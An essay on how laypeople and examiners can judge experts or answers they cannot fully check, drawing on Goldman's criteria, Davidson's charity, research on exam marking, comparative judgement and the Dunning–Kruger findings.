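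Goldman can reply that he called such evidence inconclusive, not worthless. Someone who has never studied a subject will often be unable to say anything about an opponent's evidence, so the method can at least expose an unprepared fraud. It is no help against a prepared one unless the expert can force him into a contradiction, or into a false statement about something that the listener can check. At that point the listener is relying on Aristotle's method, and how well either side performed no longer matters. (How often listeners mistake fluency for competence is a question for experiments.)

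### When does agreement add evidence?

A listener who cannot choose between two experts might ask which of them most other experts support. Goldman shows that this can be worthless even if every one of those others is reliable. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

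Suppose X would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. X's belief then has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning it is four times as likely if H is true as if H is false. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true, so the combined ratio stays at 4, even with a thousand such disciples. If Y instead reached the belief independently and is as reliable as X, Y's belief multiplies the ratio by another 4, giving 16.

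Even a follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, for example because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasons for mistakes. This is why Goldman would not side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous, since he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. Statistical methods that use agreement in place of an answer key have to meet the same condition.

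Grundmann mentions technical objections to the requirement of independence, including one from David Coady, who argued in 2006 that followers sometimes add evidence. At least one kind of follower does. Suppose Y has watched several candidates for years and chosen X because X was usually right. Even if Y now repeats everything X says, Y's choice is evidence for an evaluator who knows nothing about X. Goldman's formula can accommodate this. If reliable leaders attract more followers, then Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right, and the second bracket is greater than 1. A follower who was simply born into the sect adds no evidence by agreeing.

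John Pollock suggested that a layperson who knows of no link between two experts may assume that they are independent. Goldman replied that people in one field very often learn from the same third expert, so independence is a poor default. Levy adds that scientists ought to depend on one another, since they rely on co-authors whose work they could not repeat and on theories from neighbouring fields. How much dependence is healthy varies between fields, and only someone who knows the field can judge. A layperson therefore cannot easily show that climate sceptics are wrong when they accuse most climate scientists of groupthink.

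### Credentials and interests

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts accept. They are easy to look up, but they are better evidence of past competence than of present competence. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Levy notes that people with excellent credentials appear on both sides of many lasting disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported industry-backed campaigns that spread doubt about established science.

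An expert can also be wrong about the question at hand. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question. A person's authority on a question depends on how well-founded their belief about it is, but their expertise does not. Credentials are evidence of expertise, so they are better evidence that the solver is reliable than that this answer is correct.

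To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of drugs that looked promising. But a layperson who knows these figures has reason to give less weight to a favourable result from a company-sponsored study and more to an unfavourable one. Levy replies that sceptics make the same accusation against mainstream scientists, who depend on grants and want prestige, and that it takes expertise to judge which funding has distorted which conclusions.

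### Do these criteria only extend trust?

Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria fit reliable experts and that people use them. He objects that novices cannot apply them well when they most need help, because applying each criterion requires answering a question that only an expert could answer. He compares such novices with epistemic trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their own field. For example, a specialist in how viruses evolve may not be competent to weigh the costs and benefits of lockdowns. If trained people are unreliable outside their fields, people with no training should not expect to do better.

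Levy holds that, in practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust people with degrees from them. A climate sceptic does the same with other institutions, and may check credentials and funding just as carefully. But the sceptic started from unreliable sources, and applying the criteria more carefully would not correct this.

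Some evidence suggests that people already use Goldman's criteria. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare the criteria with Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people assess messages. Mercier found that people consider, among other things, whether a source has been right before, what the majority thinks, and whether the source's incentives match their own. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also criticise Goldman's framework for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, when large groups follow false experts in predictable ways. If they are right, some of the failures that Levy attributes to the criteria may come from the people who apply them. Elizabeth Anderson, who is more hopeful than Levy, argues that anyone with internet access and basic research skills can discover, for instance, that people who deny human-caused climate change avoid peer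 review. Levy expects the deniers to reply that the journals shut them out.

Levy's objection is strongest against judging independence or hidden bias, and weakest against judging track records. Anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happened without having to judge the astronomy behind it. Levy accepts that some records are this easy to check, but says disputes with such records tend not to last because people use the records to settle them. This explains well why the criteria help so little in long-running public controversies, where the easy checks have failed or somebody has worked to obscure them. The explanation applies much less to a solver nobody has tested yet. An evaluator who can choose the questions also has an advantage over a juror, because they can ask questions whose answers will later become checkable.

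Grundmann argues that agreement among experts is good evidence, but that laypeople cannot use it without first knowing who the experts are. He proposes that laypeople should treat as experts, in a minimal sense, those whom the scientific community has selected under its proper standards, such as open competition and rewards for critical thinking. They should then follow the consensus among those people, unless they discover that the community has broken its own standards. This is sensible advice about the safety of a vaccine, but it would not have helped anyone to recognise Ramanujan in 1913, when he had no place in the scientific community and his best results were too new for a consensus to exist.

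### Charity and the answer that looks like nonsense

So far the layperson has at least known what the expert was claiming. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter can work out what a speaker of an unknown language is claiming. Suppose the speaker utters the same sentence whenever it rains. To work out what it means, the interpreter has to know what the speaker believes, but the main evidence about his beliefs is what he says. Davidson's solution, developed in essays of the 1970s, was the principle of charity. The interpreter assigns meanings that make the speaker consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Without this principle, the interpreter would have no reason to think the sentence was about rain.

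The principle seems to cause trouble when the speaker knows more than the interpreter. If the interpreter reads people as mostly saying what he already thinks is true, a correct answer that conflicts with his beliefs may seem mistaken or meaningless to him. He may also replace it with something familiar that the speaker "must have meant". Either way, he fails to recognise a correct answer, which is a false negative, and he may not notice that the speaker gave an answer.

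For example, Ramanujan wrote to Hardy in February 1913 that, under his theory, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12, and that he expected Hardy to point him to the lunatic asylum. The statement is absurd under the ordinary meaning of a sum, because the total grows without limit.

The best reply on Davidson's behalf is that charity applies to everything a speaker says, not to each sentence separately. He held that people can disagree about something only if they agree about much else. Anyone who read the rest of Ramanujan's letters would see that he could add, and that he said this result held under a theory of his own. It is more charitable to suppose that he was using "sum" in a special sense than that he could not add. So the principle gives the interpreter a reason to look for a sense in which the strange statement is true.

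There is a sense in which 1 + 2 + 3 + … equals −1/12. For any number s greater than 1, the series 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … has a finite sum that depends on s. This sum defines the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians have a standard way of extending to other values of s. At s = −1, the terms of the series become 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the extended function equals −1/12.

This reply requires a good deal of common ground. If a solver produced only strings of symbols and shared no ordinary statements with the interpreter, the interpreter could not apply charity, and Davidson would have seen no reason to call the symbols a language. Even with common ground, charity can give an interpreter reason to think that a strange statement means something without showing that it is true. Hardy could supply the missing sense because he already knew the zeta function. A reader who did not know it could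 have given Ramanujan the benefit of the doubt, but could not have told his claim from that of a crank who had also redefined addition.

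## How do examiners assess work they cannot fully check?

Examination boards can't send every script to someone like Hardy. In England, pupils take GCSE examinations at 16, and many take A-levels two years later. One board, AQA, marked more than ten million scripts in 2018, according to its *Inside assessment* (2019). Some markers know less about a question than the person who set it, and an exceptional candidate may know more than either. So a senior examiner decides what deserves credit and writes it down in a mark scheme, which other people apply.

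### From an answer to a conclusion

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, treats a test result as the start of an argument. Anyone who wants to use the result must state each step from what the candidate did to what they want to conclude, and then look for evidence that each step holds. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, describe the four inferences that Kane usually identifies, though he doesn't require every test to have exactly these. Take a student who explains in a chemistry examination why heating a mixture speeds up a reaction:

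1. Scoring: the marker gives her four marks out of five, assuming that this reflects the quality of her answer.
2. Generalisation: the examiners assume that she would do about as well on other questions of this kind.
3. Extrapolation: they assume that she could also use her chemistry outside the examination, for example in a laboratory.
4. Decision: a university admits her.

*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the approach, points out that any of these inferences may be unjustified. The marker may have misjudged the answer, or the exam may have happened to cover the only topics the student had revised. Laboratory work may call for skills that no written exam tests.

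Raymond and colleagues note that language testers routinely add an explanation inference, the claim that the ability the test is supposed to measure accounts for the score. An examiner needs only the scoring inference to call the student's answer correct, but also needs the generalisation inference to call her reliable. Crediting her with understanding requires the explanation inference too, because she may have earned her four marks by memorising a paragraph.

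Each inference uses the conclusion of the previous one as evidence, so a marker who cannot tell whether an answer is right weakens the whole chain. Later checks may not expose the problem. Suppose a chemistry marker gives credit for technical vocabulary, whether or not the candidate uses it sensibly. A candidate who knows many technical terms will score well on this paper, on the next one, and with any other marker who has the same habit. Her scores will look stable, and a statistician could conclude that they generalise, even though they never reflected the quality of her chemistry.

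### Markers who know less

Irenka Suto and Rita Nádas, researchers at Cambridge Assessment, investigated how much a marker needs to know by comparing experienced GCSE mathematics and physics examiners with graduates who had a relevant degree but had never taught or marked (*The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, 2007). Both groups marked the same answers under a Principal Examiner, the senior examiner in charge of a paper, and attended a meeting to discuss their marking. Their accuracy differed significantly on only one of 20 mathematics questions and two of 13 physics questions, and those differences were small.

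Those graduates knew the subject but lacked experience. In *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) also recruited people who had not studied biology at university to mark a biology examination. Five groups of seven to nine people practised and then marked 50 answers to each of 23 questions. The table gives the average share of marks that matched the Principal Examiner's exactly.

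| Markers | Agreement with the Principal Examiner |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never marked | 92% |
| Biology graduates with no teaching or marking experience | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects, also without experience | 88% |
| People with no university education or experience | 87% |

Agreement depended heavily on the type of question. For 13 of the questions, markers needed only simple strategies, such as matching a word in the answer to a word in the scheme, and every group agreed almost perfectly with the Principal Examiner. Nearly all the disagreement came from the other ten, which required markers to evaluate or scrutinise what the candidate had written. If agreement on the simple questions had been exactly 100%, the overall averages would imply agreement on the harder ones of about 86% for the experienced examiners and 70% for the people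 without university education. The true figures must be slightly higher, since agreement on the simple questions wasn't quite perfect. On the harder questions, the least educated group therefore differed from the Principal Examiner roughly twice as often as the experienced examiners did.

A marker's highest level of education in any subject was the best predictor of accuracy, ahead of their education in biology. Suto and Nádas think this is most likely because marking depends mostly on following instructions and reading the scheme as its author intended. The groups were small, and marking experience was correlated with general education, so the ranking of these factors is less certain than the difference between question types.

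Markers can match fewer answers word for word in English literature and language. Meadows and Billington (2010), in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, had 359 people mark 199 part-scripts from GCSE English: 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates but not more consistent than trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Certain groups had trouble with particular questions, and surface features such as the maximum mark did not predict which ones.

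Boards have used findings like these to hire general markers for short questions with tightly defined answers. AQA still finds that people who have taught and examined the subject have the least difficulty marking extended answers. In one of its studies of A-level psychology, 98% of marks for a short question were within the permitted distance of the Principal Examiner's, compared with 72% for a longer question worth 12 marks. The knowledge that helps examiners need not be of the exact topic. In an English literature paper with a choice of set texts, examiners who taught the text a candidate had written about were no more accurate on that essay. Examiners who taught more texts were more accurate. For each additional text they taught, their marks were on average 0.27 closer to the senior examiner's, on essays worth 40 marks.

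Markers are poor judges of their own accuracy. In mathematics, Suto and Nádas found no relation between markers' confidence and their accuracy. Among physics graduates, the more confident markers tended to be less accurate. An exam board therefore cannot rely on markers to ask for help whenever they need it.

All these experiments took place outside live examinations, so no grades were at stake. Chamberlain (2011), in *Do marking reliability studies have validity?*, asked 89 examiners from a similar experiment whether they had marked as carefully as usual, and a small proportion said they had behaved differently. Such studies could therefore give slightly inaccurate estimates of everyday marking. This would matter less for comparisons between groups, unless one group took the experiment less seriously than another.

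### The mark scheme and the answer it left out

The mark schemes supplied the knowledge these markers lacked, so none of this shows that people can assess a subject they don't know. If a scheme gives one mark for "mitochondria", somebody who has never studied biology can look for the word. The marker only has to recognise an answer that the scheme's writer has already verified.

These studies also could not detect a mistake by the Principal Examiner because, as Chamberlain explains, researchers usually treat this examiner's mark as the "true" score. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* identifies the same assumption in how boards monitor their markers, and tests it. Under that assumption, when the Principal Examiner overlooks a correct answer, a marker who credits it counts as inaccurate and one who refuses credit counts as accurate.

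In *Angels on a Pin*, a 1960s story by the physics teacher Alexander Calandra, an exam asks how to find the height of a tall building with a barometer. The examiner expects candidates to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but one student proposes to lower the barometer from the roof on a rope and measure the rope. His teacher wants to give him no marks, but he claims full marks. Calandra, acting as referee, accepts that the answer is complete and correct but objects that full marks would certify a competence in physics that the answer does not show. Given a second attempt, the student suggests dropping the barometer and calculating the height from how long it takes to fall, and he gets almost full credit.

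The story may be embellished, but it separates correctness from understanding, which a mark scheme usually judges together. The rope would give the right height, so the answer deserves credit for correctness. But anyone who has used a tape measure could think of it, so it is almost no evidence of understanding physics. A marker who knew no physics could have seen that the rope would work, but not whether the second method would, because judging that requires knowing how objects fall.

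Tom Lumley, who studied the marking of writing tests, suggested in 2002 that when the guidance does not cover an untypical answer, markers have to develop their own strategies, and intuitive impressions may then influence the mark. Consistent with this, an evaluation after the 1995 national English tests for 14-year-olds, described by Tes, a magazine for teachers, found that external markers had difficulty with non-standard answers and with understanding that pupils showed only implicitly. They also regularly ticked appropriate terms when the context strongly suggested that the pupil did not understand them. The markers made errors in both directions because a scheme that rewards familiar terms can favour a pupil who has learnt the words over one who has grasped the point.

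Suto and Nádas also asked Principal Examiners which features of a question made it harder to mark. In mathematics, one feature they linked to accuracy was the number of possible alternative answers. Humanities examiners constantly face questions with many possible answers. Chamberlain notes that humanities mark schemes tend to advise on content, leaving the marker to interpret each answer, whereas science schemes specify the content. A history scheme can list likely causes of a war and allow credit for other reasonable ones, but a marker who knows little history cannot tell which of the others are reasonable. They could refer the answer to a senior examiner, but only if they suspect it might be right.

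### What agreement leaves open

According to AQA, reliability is necessary for an assessment to be valid, but not sufficient. For example, two markers who tick "metaphor" whenever it appears will agree perfectly even if half the pupils who used the word did not know what it meant.

Standardisation meetings, at which markers compare their marks with the Principal Examiner's, improved marking most when inexperienced graduates marked the more complex questions. This is good for candidates, who should not lose marks because a stricter person read their script. But Goldman's point about disciples applies here too, because once markers have learnt to follow the Principal Examiner, their agreement adds little independent evidence that the Principal Examiner is right.

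Boards also give each marker some answers, known as seeds, that senior examiners have already marked. The marker cannot tell which they are, and a board stops anyone who fails too many. AQA's markers marked about 12 million seeds in 2018. Evaluators usually don't know how many errors they miss, but seeding lets the board estimate that number for each marker. A good estimate requires many seeds. AQA's statistician Yaw Bimpeh looked at ten markers who had each marked about 20 seeds on each of six questions. In 12 of the 60 combinations of marker and question, there were too few seeds to detect an inconsistent marker with even 80% assurance. Seeds also cannot reveal an error that the senior examiner shares, because they show only departures from the senior examiner's mark.

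### When there is no mark scheme

Mathematicians normally check proofs without a mark scheme, and they do not always agree on whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians asked whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

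When the researchers showed those who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most did not change their minds, so the disagreement cannot simply be due to some people missing the flaw. They apparently thought that the argument could omit the step and still count as a proof. So even evaluators who can check every line may need to agree on how much detail a proof needs before they can agree on a mark. The same problem arises with machine-generated proofs. The study used only one argument, and mathematicians might agree more often about proofs with a plain error or no gap.

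A doctoral thesis is harder to assess because it is supposed to contain something the examiner did not know, and the examiner cannot repeat three years of experiments to check it. Mullins and Kiley (2002) interviewed 30 experienced examiners about how they assess theses for *It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize*. Most expected the thesis to pass, and they often had a firm impression of its quality by the second or third chapter. They looked for a coherent argument and a sound grasp of theory and method, and many took careless presentation as a sign that the research might be careless too.

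These are reasonable signs, because confused researchers usually write confused theses. But they are better evidence about the researcher than about any particular finding. A student who recorded a temperature wrongly, or invented the data, could still write a coherent chapter.

Many universities add an oral examination, or viva, in which the examiner can ask why the candidate chose one statistical test over another, or what would have happened to the result if half the sample had dropped out. Such questions are more valuable when someone could easily produce the written work without understanding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of students who understand a topic can hand in a good essay on it, and that 5% of those who don't can do the same. A good essay then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of understanding. If a language model raises the 5% to 50%, the ratio falls to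 1.8. Answers to follow-up questions keep their value as evidence because the student must give them without the model's help.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2025), by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University's business school, describes how the written assignments in his class on managing AI products became suspiciously good. He and his co-teacher began calling on students at random to discuss their work, and many who had submitted thoughtful assignments could not explain basic choices in them after two follow-up questions. The teachers later used an AI voice agent to examine all 36 students orally about their own projects and a case from the course. The discovery about the assignments came from ordinary teaching, not a controlled comparison, and some students who understood their work may have frozen when called on. It is still good evidence that the teachers could no longer tell from polished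 written work which students understood it.

In a viva, examiners still need to know something about a subject, such as statistical tests, to recognise a good answer about it. Without that knowledge, they can check whether the candidate's spoken answers fit the written thesis, as Aristotle's amateur questioner could. Someone who did not write the thesis would probably fail this check, but a candidate whose theory was as consistent and as false as the astrologer's could pass it.

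### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement replaces the mark scheme with a simpler task. A judge reads two scripts and says which is better, for example which shows more understanding of a concept, and then does the same with another pair. Judges never award a mark. A statistical model turns their choices into a scale, on which each script has a value. If scripts A and B have the values a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

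P(A beats B) = exp(a − b) ÷ (1 + exp(a − b))

Two scripts with equal values each have a 50% chance of winning. A script one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time, and a script two units ahead about 88%. So if judges prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and B to C in 73%, the model places A two units above C and predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. With many scripts, a computer finds the values that make the judges' choices most probable. The formula is a later variant of a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927.

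The formula uses only the differences between scripts' values, so adding ten to every value would leave the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no point that marks the boundary between right and wrong, and it can rank fifty incorrect solutions as easily as fifty correct ones. To assign grades, examiners must anchor the scale by other means, for instance by including scripts whose grades they already accept.

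Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, tested how much judges need to know. They gave 194 first-year mathematics students a written test of their understanding of multivariable calculus, then had them compare one another's answers without assessment criteria. Two randomly assigned groups of these student judges produced similar scales. The students' scale also agreed well with one from expert judges and with marks from other tests in the course. Novices who had not studied this mathematics agreed with the experts less closely than the students did, though their ranking was far from random.

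The novices could not check the calculus, so they may have relied on length, layout or confident wording, which tend to accompany good answers when students write without help. If so, their judgements would be much less reliable on scripts from a solver that always writes at length and with confidence. The students' success is more encouraging, because they were still learning the subject they judged. But they had just sat the same test, so they knew the questions well. The researchers could also compare the students' judgements with those of experts, which is impossible when an evaluator is the only available judge.

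Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*, used comparative judgement to measure understanding of p-values, derivatives and the use of letters in algebra directly. Students answered an open question on one of these topics, and experts compared the answers. The resulting scales were reliable and agreed with established tests of the same concepts. The experts used their own understanding of the subject instead of a mark scheme or a detailed definition of what understanding a derivative involves. This is an advantage when nobody can write a satisfactory definition, but the method still requires judges who know the subject.

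No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, acknowledges in *Judging GCSE English* that its scale is valid only if teachers' shared idea of good work matches the skills that examination boards reward. To check this, it compared the proportion of pupils at each school who reached grade 4 in its study with the proportion in the 2017 examinations, and found a correlation of 0.72. This supports the grades at the level of schools but is weaker evidence about individual pupils, because a method could misjudge many pupils within a school and still get the school's proportion roughly right.

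Software for comparative judgement can also flag a judge whose choices often contradict the scale. The judge may be careless, or may be the only one who noticed a serious mistake in an admired script, and the statistics are the same in either case.

### Written criteria or trained judgement?

Comparative judgement falls on the holistic side of an older dispute about whether examiners should apply explicit criteria or judge each piece of work as a whole. Supporters of criteria have a strong argument from fairness, because candidates can find out what examiners want, and anyone who believes a mark is wrong can point to the criterion the marker misapplied. Criteria also limit the influence of a marker's prejudices. A review summarised in QCA's *Research into marking quality* concluded that marking was unlikely to introduce gender or ethnic bias where mark schemes were clear and markers were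 thoroughly trained and monitored. The biology study also shows that good criteria let people mark many questions almost perfectly without knowing the subject.

Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, argued in 2009 that no list of criteria can be complete. Experienced assessors often find that a piece of work is better or worse than its scores on the separate criteria suggest, and they notice qualities that nobody had listed. Sadler wanted them to judge the work as a whole first, then explain the judgement with whatever criteria turn out to matter. His argument is especially persuasive when assessing understanding. An essay on the causes of a war could mention all ten causes on a checklist and connect none of them. A marker adding up ticks would give it full marks, but a historian reading it as a whole would see that the student had not understood how the war began.

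Trained judgement can also be inconsistent. Bloxham and Price (2015), in *External examining*, review evidence that university assessors rely largely on unwritten standards, which they learn informally by working alongside colleagues and tend to believe everybody else shares. Numerous studies have found that assessors' standards differ and that agreement between them is low, so a student's grade may depend on who reads the work. Bloxham and Price direct this criticism at the British system of external examiners, who are supposed to keep standards comparable between universities, but it applies to anyone who trusts an expert's overall impression. Written criteria do not necessarily solve the problem, because two assessors can interpret a phrase such as "critical analysis" differently.

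Sadler's remedy is calibration, in which assessors judge the same work, compare their reasons and adjust their standards. This gives trained judgement some of the consistency its critics say it lacks. But as with the boards' standardisation meetings, a group can calibrate itself to a shared mistake.

In practice, examiners combine the two approaches. Sarah Hack, whose research AQA published, had 43 people think aloud as they marked A-level psychology. They first read a long answer carefully and formed an informal impression of its quality, then reread it more quickly to evaluate it against the mark scheme. The final mark came from this second stage, but the first impression may have affected how they read the scheme, and a transcript of their thoughts could easily omit this.

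*It does not have to be either or!*, an article on assessing doctors, uses Kane's inferences to divide the work between detailed scoring and holistic judgement. Detailed scoring helps examiners mark consistently and generalise from the marks, while holistic judgement helps them decide whether a candidate could treat patients in a real hospital. This division is sensible for examiners who know medicine. An examiner who does not can follow a checklist and confirm that a trainee asked about allergies, because a doctor has already decided that the question matters. But if the trainee leaves out a listed question for a good reason that the checklist does not mention, only someone who knows medicine can tell that the omission was right.

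## What do judges reward when the person judged knows more?

Patients choosing surgeons, juries choosing between scientific witnesses and students rating lecturers usually know less than the people they are judging, and they rarely have a mark scheme to judge them by. Psychologists have measured how closely such judgements follow competence.

### Grading other people's grammar

Socrates argued that only someone who knows medicine can judge a doctor. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning made a similar claim about everyday skills, arguing that people need the same knowledge to recognise a grammatical sentence as to write one. If so, people with poor grammar should be bad judges of everyone's grammar, including their own.

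To test this, Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 students a 20-question grammar test. Each question had part of a sentence underlined, and the student decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the top and bottom quarters of scorers came back. Each person looked through five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right on each. They then saw their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The table combines these results with the before-and-after figures from Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*. A percentile is the share of fellow students a person outscores.

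| | Bottom quarter (17 people) | Top quarter (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average own score, out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average correlation between estimates and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test graded | 3.5 answers | 1.8 answers |
| True percentile on the test | 10 | 89 |
| Own estimate of that percentile, before grading | 61 | 70 |
| Own estimate of that percentile, after grading | 65 | 80 |

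The weaker graders could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but their errors were nearly twice as large as the stronger graders'. Seeing better answers did not lead them to correct their estimates of their own rank, which rose slightly but not by a statistically significant amount. The top group had assumed that other students did about as well as they did. After seeing the tests, they corrected this assumption and estimated their rank more accurately. Dunning cites a similar result with medical students who watched videos of other students conducting interviews. The best students adjusted their self-ratings towards their supervisors' ratings, and the worst did not change theirs.

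The study was small and tested only one skill, and the difference in correlations was barely statistically significant. It also compares graders in different positions, because the five tests averaged about 13 out of 20, the same as the whole group. The weaker graders were therefore mostly judging people who knew more than they did, and the stronger graders mostly people who knew less.

Another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments gives better evidence that knowledge itself improves judgement, although it tested how people judge their own work. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, then trained a random half of the students for about ten minutes to solve such problems. All the students then reviewed their original answers and marked which they thought were right. Among those who had scored in the bottom quarter, the trained students classified an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly,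 compared with 3.5 for the untrained students.

People who miss errors also tend not to know how many they miss. Dunning and a colleague put varying numbers of flaws into four studies and asked psychology graduate students to criticise the studies' methods. The students' ratings of their own performance did not reflect how many flaws they had missed. In another study that Dunning cites, first-year nursing students watched videos of themselves dressing a wound. They noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated it, while their instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors with gloves but only 15% of the errors with swabs, so an evaluator who tested them only on glove errors would have thought they were excellent judges.

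### Why a perfect script can look average

Dunning later argued that this problem, which he calls the "predicament of the flawed evaluator", affects everyone who judges someone better than themselves. He and the psychologist Jeremy Cone asked whether people recognise excellence as easily as incompetence.

Dunning described the experiment in SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview. Participants took a test of logical reasoning, then looked at other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers were right. They correctly identified someone who had scored 4 out of 20. But on average they thought someone with a perfect score had only 12 or 13 right, and offering up to $50 for a correct estimate did not help. Dunning gave these averages without sample sizes or margins of error, so they are weaker evidence than the grammar study.

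His explanation is that judges mark each answer against their own. When a better reasoner gives a different answer, the judge counts it as a mistake. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this could explain. Let s be the share of questions the candidate gets right and j the share the judge gets right. Suppose that each question has five options, that the judge's successes are unrelated to the candidate's, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options. The judge credits every answer that matches their own, so the share they credit is

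sj + (1 − s)(1 − j) ÷ 4

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions on which both choose the same wrong option. For a test of 20 questions this gives:

| Judge's own score | Credit for a script with 4 right | Credit for a script with 12 right | Credit for a script with 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 18 | 4 | 11 | 18 |

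Judges who mark by comparing a script with their own answers all score the worst script correctly, because a candidate who does no better than guessing will match anyone's answers about a fifth of the time. They give a perfect script exactly the score they would get themselves. A judge who would score 12 out of 20 therefore gives it 12, close to what Dunning reported, but gives 20 to a candidate who made all the same choices, including the eight mistakes. Such a judge can see that a perfect script is better than a poor one, but will prefer a copy of their own answers to either.

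Groups can make the same mistake. Dunning (2015) argues in *On Identifying Human Capital* that relying on the wisdom of crowds can mislead an organisation when too few of its members can identify the best idea. The NESS (2015), a science blog, describes experiments in Denmark, Iran and China in which pairs worked on a task together. Both partners overrated the weaker one and underrated the stronger one, even when the researchers widened the gap between them or paid for better performance. All the participants were men.

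Judges who have no answer of their own may give credit to a wrong one, unlike judges with a mistaken view, who may refuse credit to a correct one. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Patton and Dunning (2026) describe an experiment in which one group saw a set of scientific headlines, such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat", and another group saw the reverse of each. Only one headline in each pair can be true, so unbiased groups would accept 50% on average, but these groups accepted well over half. In a further experiment, people who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

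People admit ignorance when they have nothing to build an answer from, but can become overconfident once they have a few relevant facts. Dunning points out that hardly anyone would volunteer to perform heart surgery, while many football fans in pubs think they could manage the team better than its manager does.

### The statistical objection

Critics argue that much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves most, is a statistical artefact. Because test scores and self-ratings are imperfectly correlated, the people with the lowest scores will have self-ratings that are, on average, less extreme than their scores, an effect called regression to the mean. Most people also rate themselves above average. Together, these effects produce a large overestimate at the bottom and a small underestimate at the top, even if everyone has equal insight into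 their own ability.

Percentiles make the gap between people's self-estimates and their actual performance look larger. As Scientific American explains, people in the bottom quarter outscore only 12.5% of their peers on average, so if they believe they are slightly above average, they are wrong by nearly 50 points. *Skill and self-knowledge* goes further, claiming in its subtitle to refute the view that poor performers overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to see their mistakes.

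Dunning replies that correcting for unreliable test scores reduces the overestimate only slightly. Poor performers also overestimate how many questions they got right, a judgment that involves no comparison with other people. A more recent preregistered study of tournament chess players supports him. The players knew their official ratings and what the ratings meant, yet the weaker ones still overrated themselves, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

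The dispute is mainly about how people judge themselves, and it barely affects the finding that weaker students graded other people's tests less accurately. Regression to the mean would make the top and bottom groups more alike when they returned, so it cannot have produced the difference between them. It also cannot explain the effect of the logic training, because the training was randomly assigned. Ehrlinger (2008) cites further evidence that poor performers are worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, whether the answers are their own or someone else's.

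The objection matters more for Dunning's perfect scorers. Nobody can guess more than 20 out of 20, so any error about a perfect script must be an underestimate. If unsure judges guessed near the middle, they would underrate the best script, but they would also overrate the worst one, which Dunning reports the judges scored correctly. If judges marked scripts against their own answers, we would expect them to underrate the best script and still score the worst one correctly.

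### Students judging their teachers

Universities have collected students' opinions of their teachers for decades, which makes these ratings the largest body of evidence on people judging someone who knows more. The best-known study is Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly's *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). The researchers hired an actor and coached him to fill a lecture on game theory in medical education with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Fifty-five psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators saw the lecture live or on video. None of them detected the hoax, and most of their responses to a short questionnaire were favourable.

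The study had no control group in which a similar audience heard a sensible lecture on the same topic, so we cannot tell whether the nonsense lowered Fox's ratings. The questionnaire also asked whether he seemed interested in his subject and presented it in an interesting way, and a listener could truthfully say yes to both. The result shows that a charming lecturer can avoid detection by educated people outside his supposed field, but it does not show that listeners ignore content.

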